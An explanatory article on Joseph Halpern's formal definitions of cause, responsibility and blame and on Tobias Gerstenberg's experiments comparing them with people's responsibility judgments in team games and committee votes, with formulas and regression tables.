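# Tobias Gerstenberg's tests of Joseph Halpern's definitions of cause and responsibility

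## Halpern's definitions of cause, responsibility and blame

When several people bring about an outcome together, as when committee members pass a policy, it can be hard to decide how responsible each person is. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, has worked with several co-authors on mathematical definitions for such cases, which specify when an event caused an outcome, how responsible each contributor is, and how much blame a contributor bears given what they knew. Tobias Gerstenberg, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, has run experiments, some with Halpern, to test whether people's judgments of responsibility follow these definitions.

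Whether people's judgments match the definitions is a separate question from whether the definitions are the right rule for holding anyone to account. People might be wrong to judge by some other method, or they might follow the definitions where a court should not. Halpern (2015) wrote in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of cause is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful.

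### Structural models

The definitions apply to questions about particular events, such as whether thirty years of smoking gave David cancer last year, and not to general questions such as whether smoking causes cancer. They all start from a structural model, a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the idea with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. The equation is FF = max(L, MD) if either event is enough to start the fire, and FF = min(L, MD) if the wood is so wet that a fire needs both.

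The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The values on the right determine the value on the left, never the reverse. For example, a volcano could set the forest alight without making anyone drop a match. Background factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, determine L and MD. Only variables inside the model can be causes, so if a model has no variable for oxygen, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model.

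One works out what would have happened otherwise by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and solving the other equations again. Suppose that lightning struck and the match fell. Setting MD to 0 in the wet-wood model results in no fire, so the match made a difference. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because the forest would not have burned but for the match.

In the model where either the lightning or the match is enough to burn the forest, neither is a cause by the same test, because the other would have burned it anyway. The same problem arises whenever a committee passes a policy with more votes than it needs. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, give the case of three members who all vote for a policy that needs two votes. No member could have stopped it alone, so by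 the but-for test nobody's vote caused it to pass.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition of cause

Halpern and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose book on causality brought structural models into wide use, published a definition in 2001 that gets round the problem, and revised it in 2005. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
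2. There is some setting of the other variables, possibly different from their real values, under which the outcome depends on the event.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

Nearly all the difficulty comes from the second condition, which lets one change other variables before applying the but-for test. If the arsonist had dropped no match, the forest would have burned if and only if lightning struck, so the lightning is a cause of the fire. The same argument with the roles exchanged makes the match a cause too. In the committee of three, if a second member had voted no, the first member's vote would have decided the outcome.

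Allowing every such supposition would count too many events as causes. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it; Billy's would have done so a moment later. If one may suppose that Suzy did not throw, the breakage depends on Billy's throw, which would then also count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore required that, when the event happens, the outcome still occur under the altered setting, even if one returns any of the variables on the path from event to outcome to their real values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If one restores that fact in the imagined case where only Billy throws, the bottle stays whole, so his throw is not a cause.

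The 2005 revision addressed a remaining gap in the 2001 definition. In one example, a prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded for him, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it allows us to suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 definition requires that the prisoner still die when only some of these supposed changes are made. If C does not shoot and B holds fire, as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

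In Halpern's definitions, cause, responsibility and blame are all relative to a model. If the model of the rock-throwing has no variables for whose rock hit, Suzy and Billy count equally as causes. Halpern considers this dependence on a model an advantage, because two people who disagree about a cause can then see that they disagree about how to describe the situation. It also means that anyone applying the definitions must first defend their choice of variables.

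### Degree of responsibility

Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, an event either is a cause or is not. Each voter in an 11–0 victory is therefore as much a cause of the result as each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 victory, though most people would say that the six had more to do with it. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Halpern and Hana Chockler, a computer scientist then at Northeastern University, defined a degree of responsibility that separates the two cases. An action is pivotal when changing it alone would have changed the outcome. An action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it pivotal, or 0 if the action is not a cause. The lightning and the match each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the fire when either alone would start it, and 1 when the fire needs both.

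Gerstenberg's experiments test this number against people's judgments. Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum call it pivotality in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, and in their committees k is the number of other members who would have had to vote differently. This gives a formula for votes. Let S be the number of yes votes and T the threshold, the number of yes votes a policy needs to pass.

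If the policy passes, the number of yes votes, S, is at least the threshold, T. A yes voter is pivotal when there are exactly T yes votes, because the policy would then fail without that vote. For the count to fall from S to T, S − T other yes voters must change their votes, so k = S − T and each yes voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(S − T + 1).

If the policy fails, S is below T. A no voter would be pivotal if the policy were one vote short, at T − 1 yes votes, which would require T − 1 − S other no voters to switch to yes. Each no voter's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by one more than that number of switches, or 1/(T − S). In a committee of five with a threshold of three and a single yes vote, each of the four no voters gets 1/2. Members who voted against the outcome get 0 whether the policy passes or fails.

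An election between two candidates with eleven voters has a threshold of six:

| Result | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree of each winning voter | Sum over winning voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |

The degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, as the last column shows. Six people can each be fully responsible for one result, and the sum falls as the majority grows. Halpern warns that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all". Dividing a fine or a reward among the voters would require a further rule for turning degrees into portions.

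Halpern also calls the measure naive. Responsibility might fall faster than 1/(k+1), for instance as 1/2^k, or it might depend on how many different ways there are to make an action pivotal. One of his own examples shows a problem with the measure. Voter 1 controls eight votes, voter 2 controls three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all his votes together, voter 2 has responsibility 0, because voter 1 decides the election whatever voter 2 does. If they may split their votes, voter 2's responsibility rises to 1/2, because voter 2 would be pivotal after one change, voter 1 splitting his votes four and four. Voter 2 would still get 1/2 if he controlled one vote and voter 1 controlled a thousand. Giving weights to the variables would lower voter 2's score, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

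### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility is defined for known facts. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect, given what it knew or ought to have known. This is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each situation.

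Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Before firing, each had a one in ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has the live bullets has a degree of blame of 1 by his own beliefs, but a degree of responsibility of 0.

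Halpern's definition of blame doesn't specify whose beliefs to use, and the choice can greatly change the degree of blame. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient might die of it. Relative to what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the side effect was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. Relative to what the doctor would have believed after checking, the degree is high. The calculation is the same in both cases, and a court can't use it to decide which beliefs should count.

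Neither measure covers everything people mean by responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the agent's alternatives, though they acknowledged that moral judgment seems to need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner later proposed separate definitions of intention and blameworthiness in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which take into account how much the agent values each outcome.

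### Normality

Definitions that use only the equations can't handle some cases. Suppose an assassin has a lethal poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard who doesn't know this puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved him. Yet the equation for his survival, which is true if the assassin holds back or the bodyguard acts, has the same form as the equation for a forest fire that starts if lightning strikes or a match falls. A definition that uses only the equations and counts the match as a cause of the fire must therefore also count the antidote as a cause of the survival.

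Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, responded by adding information about what normally happens. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock then developed this into an ordering of possible situations from more to less normal. When one changes other variables to test for a cause, the resulting situation must be at least as normal as what happened. The antidote would matter only if the assassin had poisoned the coffee, and that situation does not meet the standard, so the bodyguard is no longer a cause. Normal can mean frequent, morally proper or in line with a convention. The restriction can also affect the degree of responsibility, because it rules out some of the changes that would make an action pivotal.

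A modeller can now dismiss any cause by ranking the inconvenient situation low enough. Halpern concedes this but answers that research on how people reason about alternatives narrows the choice of ranking. The definition therefore relies on psychology at a point where one might have hoped it could correct people's intuitions.

### The 2015 modification

Halpern's 2015 modification simplifies the second condition. When changing the candidate cause, one may now hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. In the Suzy and Billy example, if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever other variables one holds at their actual values.

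The definition gives a different answer when the lightning and the match both occur and either alone would start the fire. Removing one leaves the fire burning, and the definition does not allow testing one by supposing the other absent. The cause is therefore the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of it. Likewise, no single vote is a cause of the 11–0 election result. Any six votes together are a cause, because switching six to the loser makes the result 5–6, while switching only five would not change the winner, so every voter is part of some six-vote cause.

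In votes between two options, the modified definition gives the same degrees of responsibility as before. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, restate the measure for the modified definition as 1/k, where k is now the number of events that make up the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. For the 11–0 vote, the cause is six votes and nothing is held fixed, so the degree is again 1/6. More generally, a passed policy fails only if S − T + 1 yes voters switch together, and a failed one passes only if T − S no voters do. These numbers are the denominators of the two formulas above.

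The definitions give different results when there are three candidates. Suppose A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, B's two supporters are causes of A's victory. This is because if eight of A's voters switched to C, A would lead C by nine to eight, and a B supporter who also switched to C would produce a tie. Chockler and Halpern's measure therefore gives each B supporter a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for a result they voted against, only slightly less than the 1/8 it gives each A supporter. Under the modified definition, B's supporters get 0, which seems clearly better.

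The definition of cause is still disputed. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) derives twelve more candidates, relying mostly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples, and recommends one of them. Judgments about simple committee votes cannot settle the dispute. When members can only vote yes or no, each voter's degree of responsibility is the same under the original and modified definitions, so people's ratings can be evidence for or against the formula 1/(k+1), but not for one definition over the other.

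## Tests of closeness to being pivotal in teams and committees

The first experiment to test the formula 1/(k+1) against people's judgments used a counting game. In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people each play ten rounds in a team with three computer players. In each round, the participant had twelve seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Participants then saw how far off each player's answer was and whether the team had won. They rated every player's responsibility for the result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

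Each group of participants played under a different rule. Under the first rule, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if any player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it won if at least one player had the exact answer. The same errors can therefore make a player pivotal under one rule but not another.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the formula with two other models. Suppose the second rule applies and the four players are off by 4, 3, 2 and 1. A matching model assigns blame in proportion to error, so the players get 4, 3, 2 and 1. A model that uses only the but-for test gives everyone 0, because two players exceeded the limit and neither could have changed the result alone. The formula, multiplied by 10 to fit the scale, gives 5, 5, 0 and 0, because each of those two players would have been pivotal if the other had stayed within the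 limit.

The formula fit the ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was .61, compared with .46 for the but-for model and .42 for the matching model. It was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, and the matching model was the best fit for the other 17. None of the three models had adjustable parameters, so greater flexibility can't explain the formula's better fit. But participants also took the size of the errors into account. Under the second rule, they blamed a player more for being off by 4 than by 3, although either error was enough to lose the round. The formula treats the two errors alike because k is a number of players, not points.

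### Substitutes and complements

All the players in the triangle game had the same role, so the results could have had a simpler explanation. When fewer players fail, each is closer to being pivotal, but fewer people also share the blame. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, separated the two explanations by giving 83 students a story about a cooking contest. Chefs A and B each make a starter, C makes the main dish and D makes the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed.

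If all four chefs fail, A would be pivotal only if C and D had succeeded, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If only B succeeds, B would also have to fail for A to be pivotal, so the degree falls to 1/4. If only C succeeds, it rises to 1/2. Dividing the blame equally among the chefs who failed would raise A's share from 1/4 to 1/3 in both cases.

On a seven-point scale, A's average blame was 5.55 when everyone failed, 4.46 when B succeeded and 5.43 when C succeeded. The formula explains why B's success lowered A's blame, which equal sharing can't, but it also predicts that A's blame would rise when C succeeded, and it didn't. In a repeat with 61 students and a different task, A's blame rose reliably only when both C and D succeeded, which made A pivotal.

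Another result went against the formula. When all four chefs failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, though each of the four was two changes from being pivotal. Zultan and colleagues pointed out that there is only one way to make A pivotal, while C becomes pivotal if D succeeds along with either A or B. Halpern had himself suggested that the number of ways might matter. They therefore replaced k with

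1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where each n is the number of changes along one route to being pivotal. C has two routes of two changes each, so k becomes 1 and C's degree of responsibility rises to 1/2, while A's stays at 1/3.

A third experiment, with 40 people, tested the extension on a team that needed D to succeed, along with either C or both A and B. When everyone fails, the original formula gives C and D a responsibility of 1/2 each. The extended formula gives D 0.6 because D could also become pivotal in a second way, which requires more changes. On a scale from 0 to 20, blame ratings averaged 19.25 for D and 15.35 for C.

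### Criticality

Counting routes does not help with a much simpler case, in which two people on a team both fail. If one success would have been enough for the team, each person was pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed both to succeed, each has a degree of only 1/2, because the other would have had to succeed as well. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, put cases like this to 40 people, who gave the opposite ordering, holding a person more responsible when the team had needed both. Judgments also reversed the formula's ordering in teams of four, where it gives 1 if any one member's success would have been enough and 1/4 if the team needed all four to succeed.

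Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people also consider criticality, which is how much the group's chance of success depended on a person before anyone acted. One way to define it is

criticality = 1 − p(success | the person fails) / p(success | the person succeeds).

Suppose two people each have a 0.5 chance of succeeding. If the team needs both to succeed, its chance of winning is 0 when one person fails and 0.5 when that person succeeds, so each person's criticality is 1 − 0/0.5 = 1. If the team needs only one to succeed, its chance of winning is 0.5 when one person fails and 1 when that person succeeds, so each person's criticality is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5.

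A person's chance of being pivotal is a poor measure of criticality, as Lagnado and Gerstenberg explain in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*. In a two-person team that needs both people to succeed, each is pivotal when the other succeeds. If one success is enough, each is pivotal when the other fails. When success and failure are equally likely, the chance of being pivotal is one half in both teams, yet people call a person more critical when the team needs both. *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) later found that ratings of criticality best fit the credit a person could expect for a group success, ignoring failures.

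Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame correctly predicts more blame for failing when the team needs both people to succeed than when either is enough. If the team needs both, someone who fails has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the other succeeds and 1/2 if the other fails, which averages 3/4. If either is enough, the degree is 1 if the other fails and 0 if the other succeeds, since the team then wins, and the average is 1/2. But for someone who succeeds, the same calculation gives 1/2 when the team needs both and 3/4 when either is enough, whereas participants gave more credit when the team needed both.

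Other comparisons in the 2013 experiment varied one factor at a time. In teams that could not win without player A, A's average rating out of 100 was 48 when A was two changes from being pivotal, 58 when A was one change away and 82 when A was pivotal. In another comparison, A was always one change from being pivotal, and A's average rating was 25 when A was one of three players who could replace each other and 66 when the team could not win without A.

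Across all 36 situations, the formula alone correlated .77 with the average ratings, and a weighted average of the formula and criticality correlated .90. Combining criticality with the plain but-for test gave a correlation of .89, so the overall fit is weak evidence that people use degrees of closeness. Comparisons between cases in which A was not pivotal, such as the rise from 48 to 58, are better evidence, though that rise was small.

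The weighted average of pivotality and criticality also mispredicts the case that led to it. With equal weights, the two failing teams tie, because one person scores 1 on the first measure and 1/2 on the second, and the other scores the reverse. Lagnado and Gerstenberg report that the single weight that best fitted all the data slightly favoured pivotality, so the model still put the two cases in the wrong order. Criticality clearly affects the ratings, but the model matched people's judgments only when the weight could change from one set of situations to another.

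Adding criticality also fails to distinguish some of the cases in which the formula reaches its maximum of 1. A was pivotal and equally critical in two of the losing teams, but A's blame averaged 95 in one and 84 in the other. Lagnado and colleagues suggested that people blame a person more when it would take more changes to stop that person from being pivotal.

### The committee experiment

In the team games, observers had no reason to expect one player to do better than another, but when committee members belong to political parties, observers can use party membership to guess how each will vote. In 2015, Gerstenberg and colleagues, now including Halpern, used such committees in an experiment to test closeness to being pivotal alongside criticality and two kinds of normality.

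They recruited 208 people in the United States through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw committees of three or five members voting on a policy that one party supported. The screen showed every member's party and vote, as well as the threshold. Participants then rated how responsible a given member was for the policy passing or failing, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

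There are 5,312 possible combinations of parties, votes and thresholds. Many differ only in the order of the members, and removing these duplicates left 340. The researchers then dropped every situation in which most of the committee voted against their own party. This left 170 situations, 140 of them with five members. Each participant judged 17 situations. In 80 situations participants rated one Democrat and one Republican, and in the other 90 they rated a single member, so the experiment produced 250 mean judgments.

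At every threshold, ratings rose as the voter came closer to being pivotal, but pivotal voters' ratings also varied with the threshold. In a committee of five, a pivotal no voter got the most responsibility for a policy failing when the threshold was five and the other four had all voted yes. A pivotal yes voter got the most responsibility for a policy passing when the threshold was one and everyone else had voted no.

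The first of the two measures of normality, situational normality, captures this pattern. It is the share of the committee, including the voter, that voted the same way as the voter. In a committee of five, it is 1/5 for someone who votes alone and 1 for everyone in a unanimous vote. The second measure, dispositional normality, is 1 if the voter followed their party's position and 0 otherwise. The equation printed in the paper depends only on whether the voter's party is the one supporting the policy, so it agrees with this definition for yes votes but not for no votes.

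A member's party also affects criticality. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat vote on a policy that Republicans support and that needs one yes vote. If the Republican has a 75% chance of voting yes and the Democrat 25%, the Republican's criticality is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75 and the Democrat's is 0.25. If both vote no and the policy fails, the Republican was more critical and also went against the party, and both are reasons to hold the Republican more responsible. If both vote yes, the Republican was still more critical, but the Democrat went against the party, so the two considerations conflict. The researchers therefore expected a member's party to matter more when a policy failed.

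The ratings fitted this prediction. When a policy failed, participants held members of the party that supported it more responsible than members of the other party (p = .01), though the effect was small (r = .13). When a policy passed, the difference was not significant (p = .48). This could be because two opposite influences cancelled out, or because party had no influence on judgments of passed policies.

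To estimate the separate contributions, Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted three regressions to the 250 mean judgments:

| Regression | Share of variance explained (R²) | Constant | Pivotality | Situational normality | Dispositional normality | Criticality | Policy passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | .33 | 45.16 | 24.11 | – | – | −1.16 | – |
| Model 2 | .54 | 71.02 | 15.95 | −26.82 | −3.67 | – | – |
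| Model 3 | .62 | 63.35 | 15.14 | −27.03 | −3.66 | 6.66 | 8.93 |

Model 1 explains a third of the variance, nearly all of it through pivotality, since the coefficient for criticality is not significantly different from zero. Model 2, which replaces criticality with the two kinds of normality, explains 54%. In Model 2, for a committee of five, a lone vote adds about 21 points compared with a unanimous vote, and the highest pivotality adds about 13 compared with the lowest, 1/5. Voting against one's party adds less than 4 points.

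Model 3 includes all the factors and whether the policy passed, and its predictions correlate .79 with the mean judgments used to fit it. Criticality has a significant effect only in this model, so the evidence that it matters in votes depends on which other factors the regression includes. Other things being equal, participants also gave yes voters about nine points more for a policy that passed than they gave no voters for one that failed, a difference that nothing in the formula would produce.

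Three voters in committees of five show what the regression adds to the formula. Model 2 predicts a rating of

71.02 + 15.95 × pivotality − 3.67 × dispositional normality − 26.82 × situational normality,

assuming that the researchers did not standardise the predictors. The different constants support this assumption, because standardised predictors would have given all three models the same constant.

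| Voter | Threshold | Pivotality | Dispositional normality | Situational normality | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone yes voter from the opposing party | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 82 |
| Member of a unanimous yes vote, all from the supporting party | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 44 |
| Member of a unanimous yes vote, all from the supporting party | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 56 |

The two unanimous votes differ only in the threshold, and the formula correctly gives more responsibility to the member whose vote was needed to pass the policy. But it makes that member five times as responsible as the other, while the predicted ratings are 56 and 44. A slider running from "not at all" to "very much" may not measure ratios, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the order of the ratings. The lone yes voter is a clearer problem for the formula, which gives this voter the same score of 1 as a member of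 the unanimous committee with a threshold of five. The regression predicts ratings about 25 points apart for these two voters, and situational normality accounts for more than 21 of those points.

Halpern's use of normality would not close this gap. In his definitions, normality limits which situations one may imagine when looking for a cause. Both of these voters are pivotal without any imagined change to the other votes, so the formula already gives them its highest score. Langenhoff and colleagues later reanalysed the data with a model that accounts for what a vote reveals about the voter.

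Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a degree of responsibility of 0 to members whose vote went against the outcome, such as those who opposed a policy that passed. The experiment did not test this, because participants rated only members whose vote agreed with the outcome. The triangle game did ask for ratings of every player, including those to whom the measure gave 0, but we cannot tell from its results how people judge the losing side of a vote.

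### Replacing the person

All these measures are based on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. One can also consider what would have happened if someone else had been in that person's place. Courts use both comparisons. Jurors consider what a reasonable person would have done to decide whether a defendant was careless, and apply the but-for test to decide whether the carelessness caused the harm. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) proposed that people hold contributors less responsible the easier they would have been to replace.

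In their experiments, a village builds a ship with one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, and participants rate how responsible each of the three is for the finished ship. The village may have other people in each trade who could have stepped in. If potential replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding at least one is

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

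Each of the three experiments had 100 participants, half of whom judged gears in a machine instead of craftspeople.

The first experiment varied the number of possible replacements from none to three. Ratings fell as the number grew, and the first replacement made the largest difference. As Wu and Gerstenberg acknowledge, Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts the same pattern, because a carpenter with three possible replacements would be pivotal only if all three were unavailable.

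The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four replacements got an average rating of 69.5 when all four were busy and 63.3 when all four had time to help. The formula gives 1/5 in both cases, because each involves four changes. With the availabilities that best fitted the data, 0.25 for a busy replacement and 0.75 for a free one, replaceability is 0.68 in the first case and almost 1 in the second. The six-point difference in ratings is small on a 100-point scale, and a model that left out replacements best fitted 17 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. The ship or machine was always a success, so the experiments did not test whether being easy to replace also reduces a person's blame for a failure.

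## A model that adds what a vote reveals about the voter

In 2016 Christopher Suprun, a Republican elector from Texas, refused to vote for Donald Trump in the Electoral College, although Trump had won the state. If Trump had lost by a few votes, Republicans would presumably have blamed Suprun more than a Democratic elector who also voted against Trump, but the formula 1/(k+1) gives the two the same degree of responsibility. Langenhoff and colleagues, who include Halpern and Gerstenberg, use the example to argue that people also judge by what an action reveals about the person. Everyone expected the Democrat's vote, so observers learned something new only from Suprun's.

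Their model therefore has two parts. Dispositional inference is what an observer learns about a person from their action, and causal attribution is the observer's assessment of the part the action played in the outcome. The model adds them:

responsibility = α + β₁ × dispositional inference + β₂ × causal attribution,

where the weights β₁ and β₂ and the constant α come from fitting the equation to people's ratings.

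The idea comes from *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018), in which people judged goalkeepers facing penalties and game-show contestants guessing where a two-coloured spinner would stop. Goalkeepers got more credit for a save when they dived to the less likely side, which suggested skill. But contestants got less credit for a correct guess when they chose the less likely colour, which suggested poor judgment.

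### Surprise and importance

In the voting studies, Langenhoff and colleagues measure dispositional inference by how surprising a vote was. They assume that a member's vote depends on how strongly the member's party supports the policy, how good the policy is, and the member's personal preference. An observer can estimate party support and policy quality from the other members' votes. If both make a yes vote likely and the member votes no, the observer attributes the vote to personal preference.

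The calculation starts with probabilities for party support and quality. With the settings that best fitted the ratings, support averages 0.67 for the party that backs the policy and 0.33 for the other party, and quality averages 0.5. A member's chance of voting yes is the mean of party support and quality, so it starts at 0.58 for a member of the supporting party and 0.42 for a member of the other party. The other members' votes then change these estimates by Bayes' rule:

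p(support, quality | votes) ∝ p(votes | support, quality) × p(support) × p(quality).

Surprise is the difference between the actual vote (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the updated chance of a yes vote.

Causal attribution, which the studies measure by how important a vote was, has its own equation:

causal attribution = α + β₁ × pivotality + β₂ × number of causes.

The number of causes is the number of members who voted in line with the outcome, and it has a negative weight in the model. Langenhoff and colleagues justify including it with the example of bystanders in an emergency. If nobody helps, every bystander is pivotal, because any one of them could have saved the victim. The formula therefore gives each bystander a degree of responsibility of 1, however many there are, but people feel less responsible in a larger crowd.

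In their worked example, a committee of five votes on a policy that Democrats support and that needs all five votes to pass. The Democrats Bridget and Christie and the Republican Emma vote yes. Allie, a Democrat, and Dalia, a Republican, vote no, so the policy fails. Allie would have been pivotal if Dalia had voted yes, so Allie's pivotality is 1/2, and the number of causes is 2. Both figures are the same for Dalia.

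Allie and Dalia both voted no, but Allie's vote was more surprising. The other two Democrats and one of the two Republicans voted yes, which raises Allie's chance of voting yes from 0.58 to 0.61. Because she voted no, the surprise of her vote is also 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.44 for Dalia's vote. The model therefore assigns more responsibility to Allie, although the formula assigns the two equal responsibility.

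### Testing the two parts separately

In Experiment 1, 40 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw 27 committee votes. In each, they rated how surprising one member's vote was and how important it was for the outcome, on scales from 0 to 100.

The Bayesian model's predictions correlated .98 with the average surprise ratings. Party membership accounts for much of this fit, since a model that considered only whether members voted with their party reached .95. A yes vote from the opposing party was about ten points more surprising when everyone else voted no than when one other member also voted yes, and the Bayesian model predicted this difference too. Langenhoff and colleagues chose the model's starting probabilities to fit these same ratings, so the .98 doesn't show how well it would predict new ones.

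Pivotality and the number of causes together correlated .92 with the average importance ratings. The correlation was .88 for pivotality alone and .54 for the number of causes alone. The formula 1/(k+1) is thus a good first approximation to how important people think a vote was.

The clearest departure from it again comes from comparing a lone yes voter whose vote was enough with a member of a unanimous committee that needed all five votes. Both votes were pivotal, but Langenhoff and colleagues estimate that people considered the lone vote 22 points more important. They attribute the difference to the number of causes, which was one for the lone voter and five for the unanimous committee.

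That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because some of the difference could reflect how unexpected the lone vote was. The lone voter had also gone against his party and everyone else on the committee. The 22 points are a regression estimate from all 27 votes, about 5.5 points for each additional cause, and the regression did not include surprise.

### The 2015 ratings reanalysed

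In Experiment 2, participants judged responsibility itself. The experiment has the same numbers of participants, situations and average judgments as the committee experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, and Langenhoff and colleagues say they published part of the research in 2015. Experiment 2 is therefore a new analysis of the earlier experiment, not a replication.

The full model correlated .77 with the average responsibility ratings. A model with only pivotality and the number of causes reached .76, and one with only surprise reached .29. Cross-validation, which checks how well a model predicts individual ratings left out of the fitting, still clearly favoured the full model. Surprise can improve these individual predictions while adding little to the correlation with the averages, because the cross-validation allows some participants to give surprise more weight than others.

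The fitted equation is

responsibility = 59.94 + 21.68 × surprise + 13.52 × pivotality − 5.72 × number of causes.

The coefficients are hard to compare directly because the three measures have different ranges. The last column below shows how much each can change a rating in a committee of five:

| Measure | Coefficient | Range | Largest effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 21.68 | about 0.36 to 0.64 | 6 points |
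| Pivotality | 13.52 | 0.2 to 1 | 11 points |
| Number of causes | −5.72 | 1 to 5 | 23 points |

Surprise has the largest coefficient but the smallest effect. The equation gives Allie a rating of about 68 and Dalia about 65, so the difference the formula misses is less than four points. The number of causes has about twice the effect of pivotality.

The number of causes is also less new than it looks. Since participants rated only members on the winning side, everyone who voted the same way as the rated member counts as a cause, which means that

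number of causes = committee size × situational normality.

The coefficients are consistent with this. In the 2015 regression with both kinds of normality, situational normality had a coefficient of −26.82, or −5.4 per matching vote in a committee of five. This is close to the new coefficient of −5.72 per cause.

In 2015, the researchers treated this variable as a measure of expectation, reasoning that a vote is less normal when few others vote the same way. In 2021, they treated it as a measure of causal role, reasoning that each vote matters less when more votes contribute. The ratings cannot distinguish between these interpretations, because the variable has the same values under both, apart from the scaling by committee size.

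This affects how to read the comparison between .76 for the causal part and .29 for surprise. If the number of causes belongs with expectation, the causal part is pivotality alone. The 2015 regression with only pivotality and criticality explained a third of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .57. The claim that causal role dominates these judgments therefore depends partly on how the researchers classified the number of causes.

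A second analysis avoids that choice. Of the 27 votes in Experiment 1, 24 also appeared in the responsibility experiment. Langenhoff and colleagues used the first group's average surprise and importance ratings to predict the second group's average responsibility ratings, and the predictions correlated .86 with the actual averages. Each additional point of importance raised the predicted responsibility rating by 0.43 points, and each additional point of surprise raised it by 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.26. This is better evidence for the two-part model because the people who rated surprise and importance were not the people who rated responsibility. But the contribution of surprise is small, and its interval only just excludes zero.

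### Responsibility and wrongfulness

Experiment 3 left out political parties. Participants saw committees of five pass a policy and rated the members who had voted for it. One group judged how responsible the members were for changing the font of government documents to Arial. Another judged how responsible they were for introducing corporal punishment in schools, and a third judged how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Langenhoff and colleagues recruited 314 people and analysed 236, leaving out those who failed an attention check or did not consider the font change neutral or corporal punishment bad.

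They expected pivotality to matter less for the responsibility of people who voted for a bad policy, and not at all for wrongfulness. The table gives the average ratings and the effects of the two causal measures, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Policy and question | Average rating | Effect of pivotality | Effect of each additional cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Font, responsibility | 66 | 38.4 (22.8 to 53.0) | −2.8 (−5.8 to 0.2) |
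| Corporal punishment, responsibility | 78 | 9.1 (−6.2 to 23.0) | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) |
| Corporal punishment, wrongfulness | 89 | −0.1 (−4.5 to 3.9) | 0.2 (−0.7 to 1.0) |

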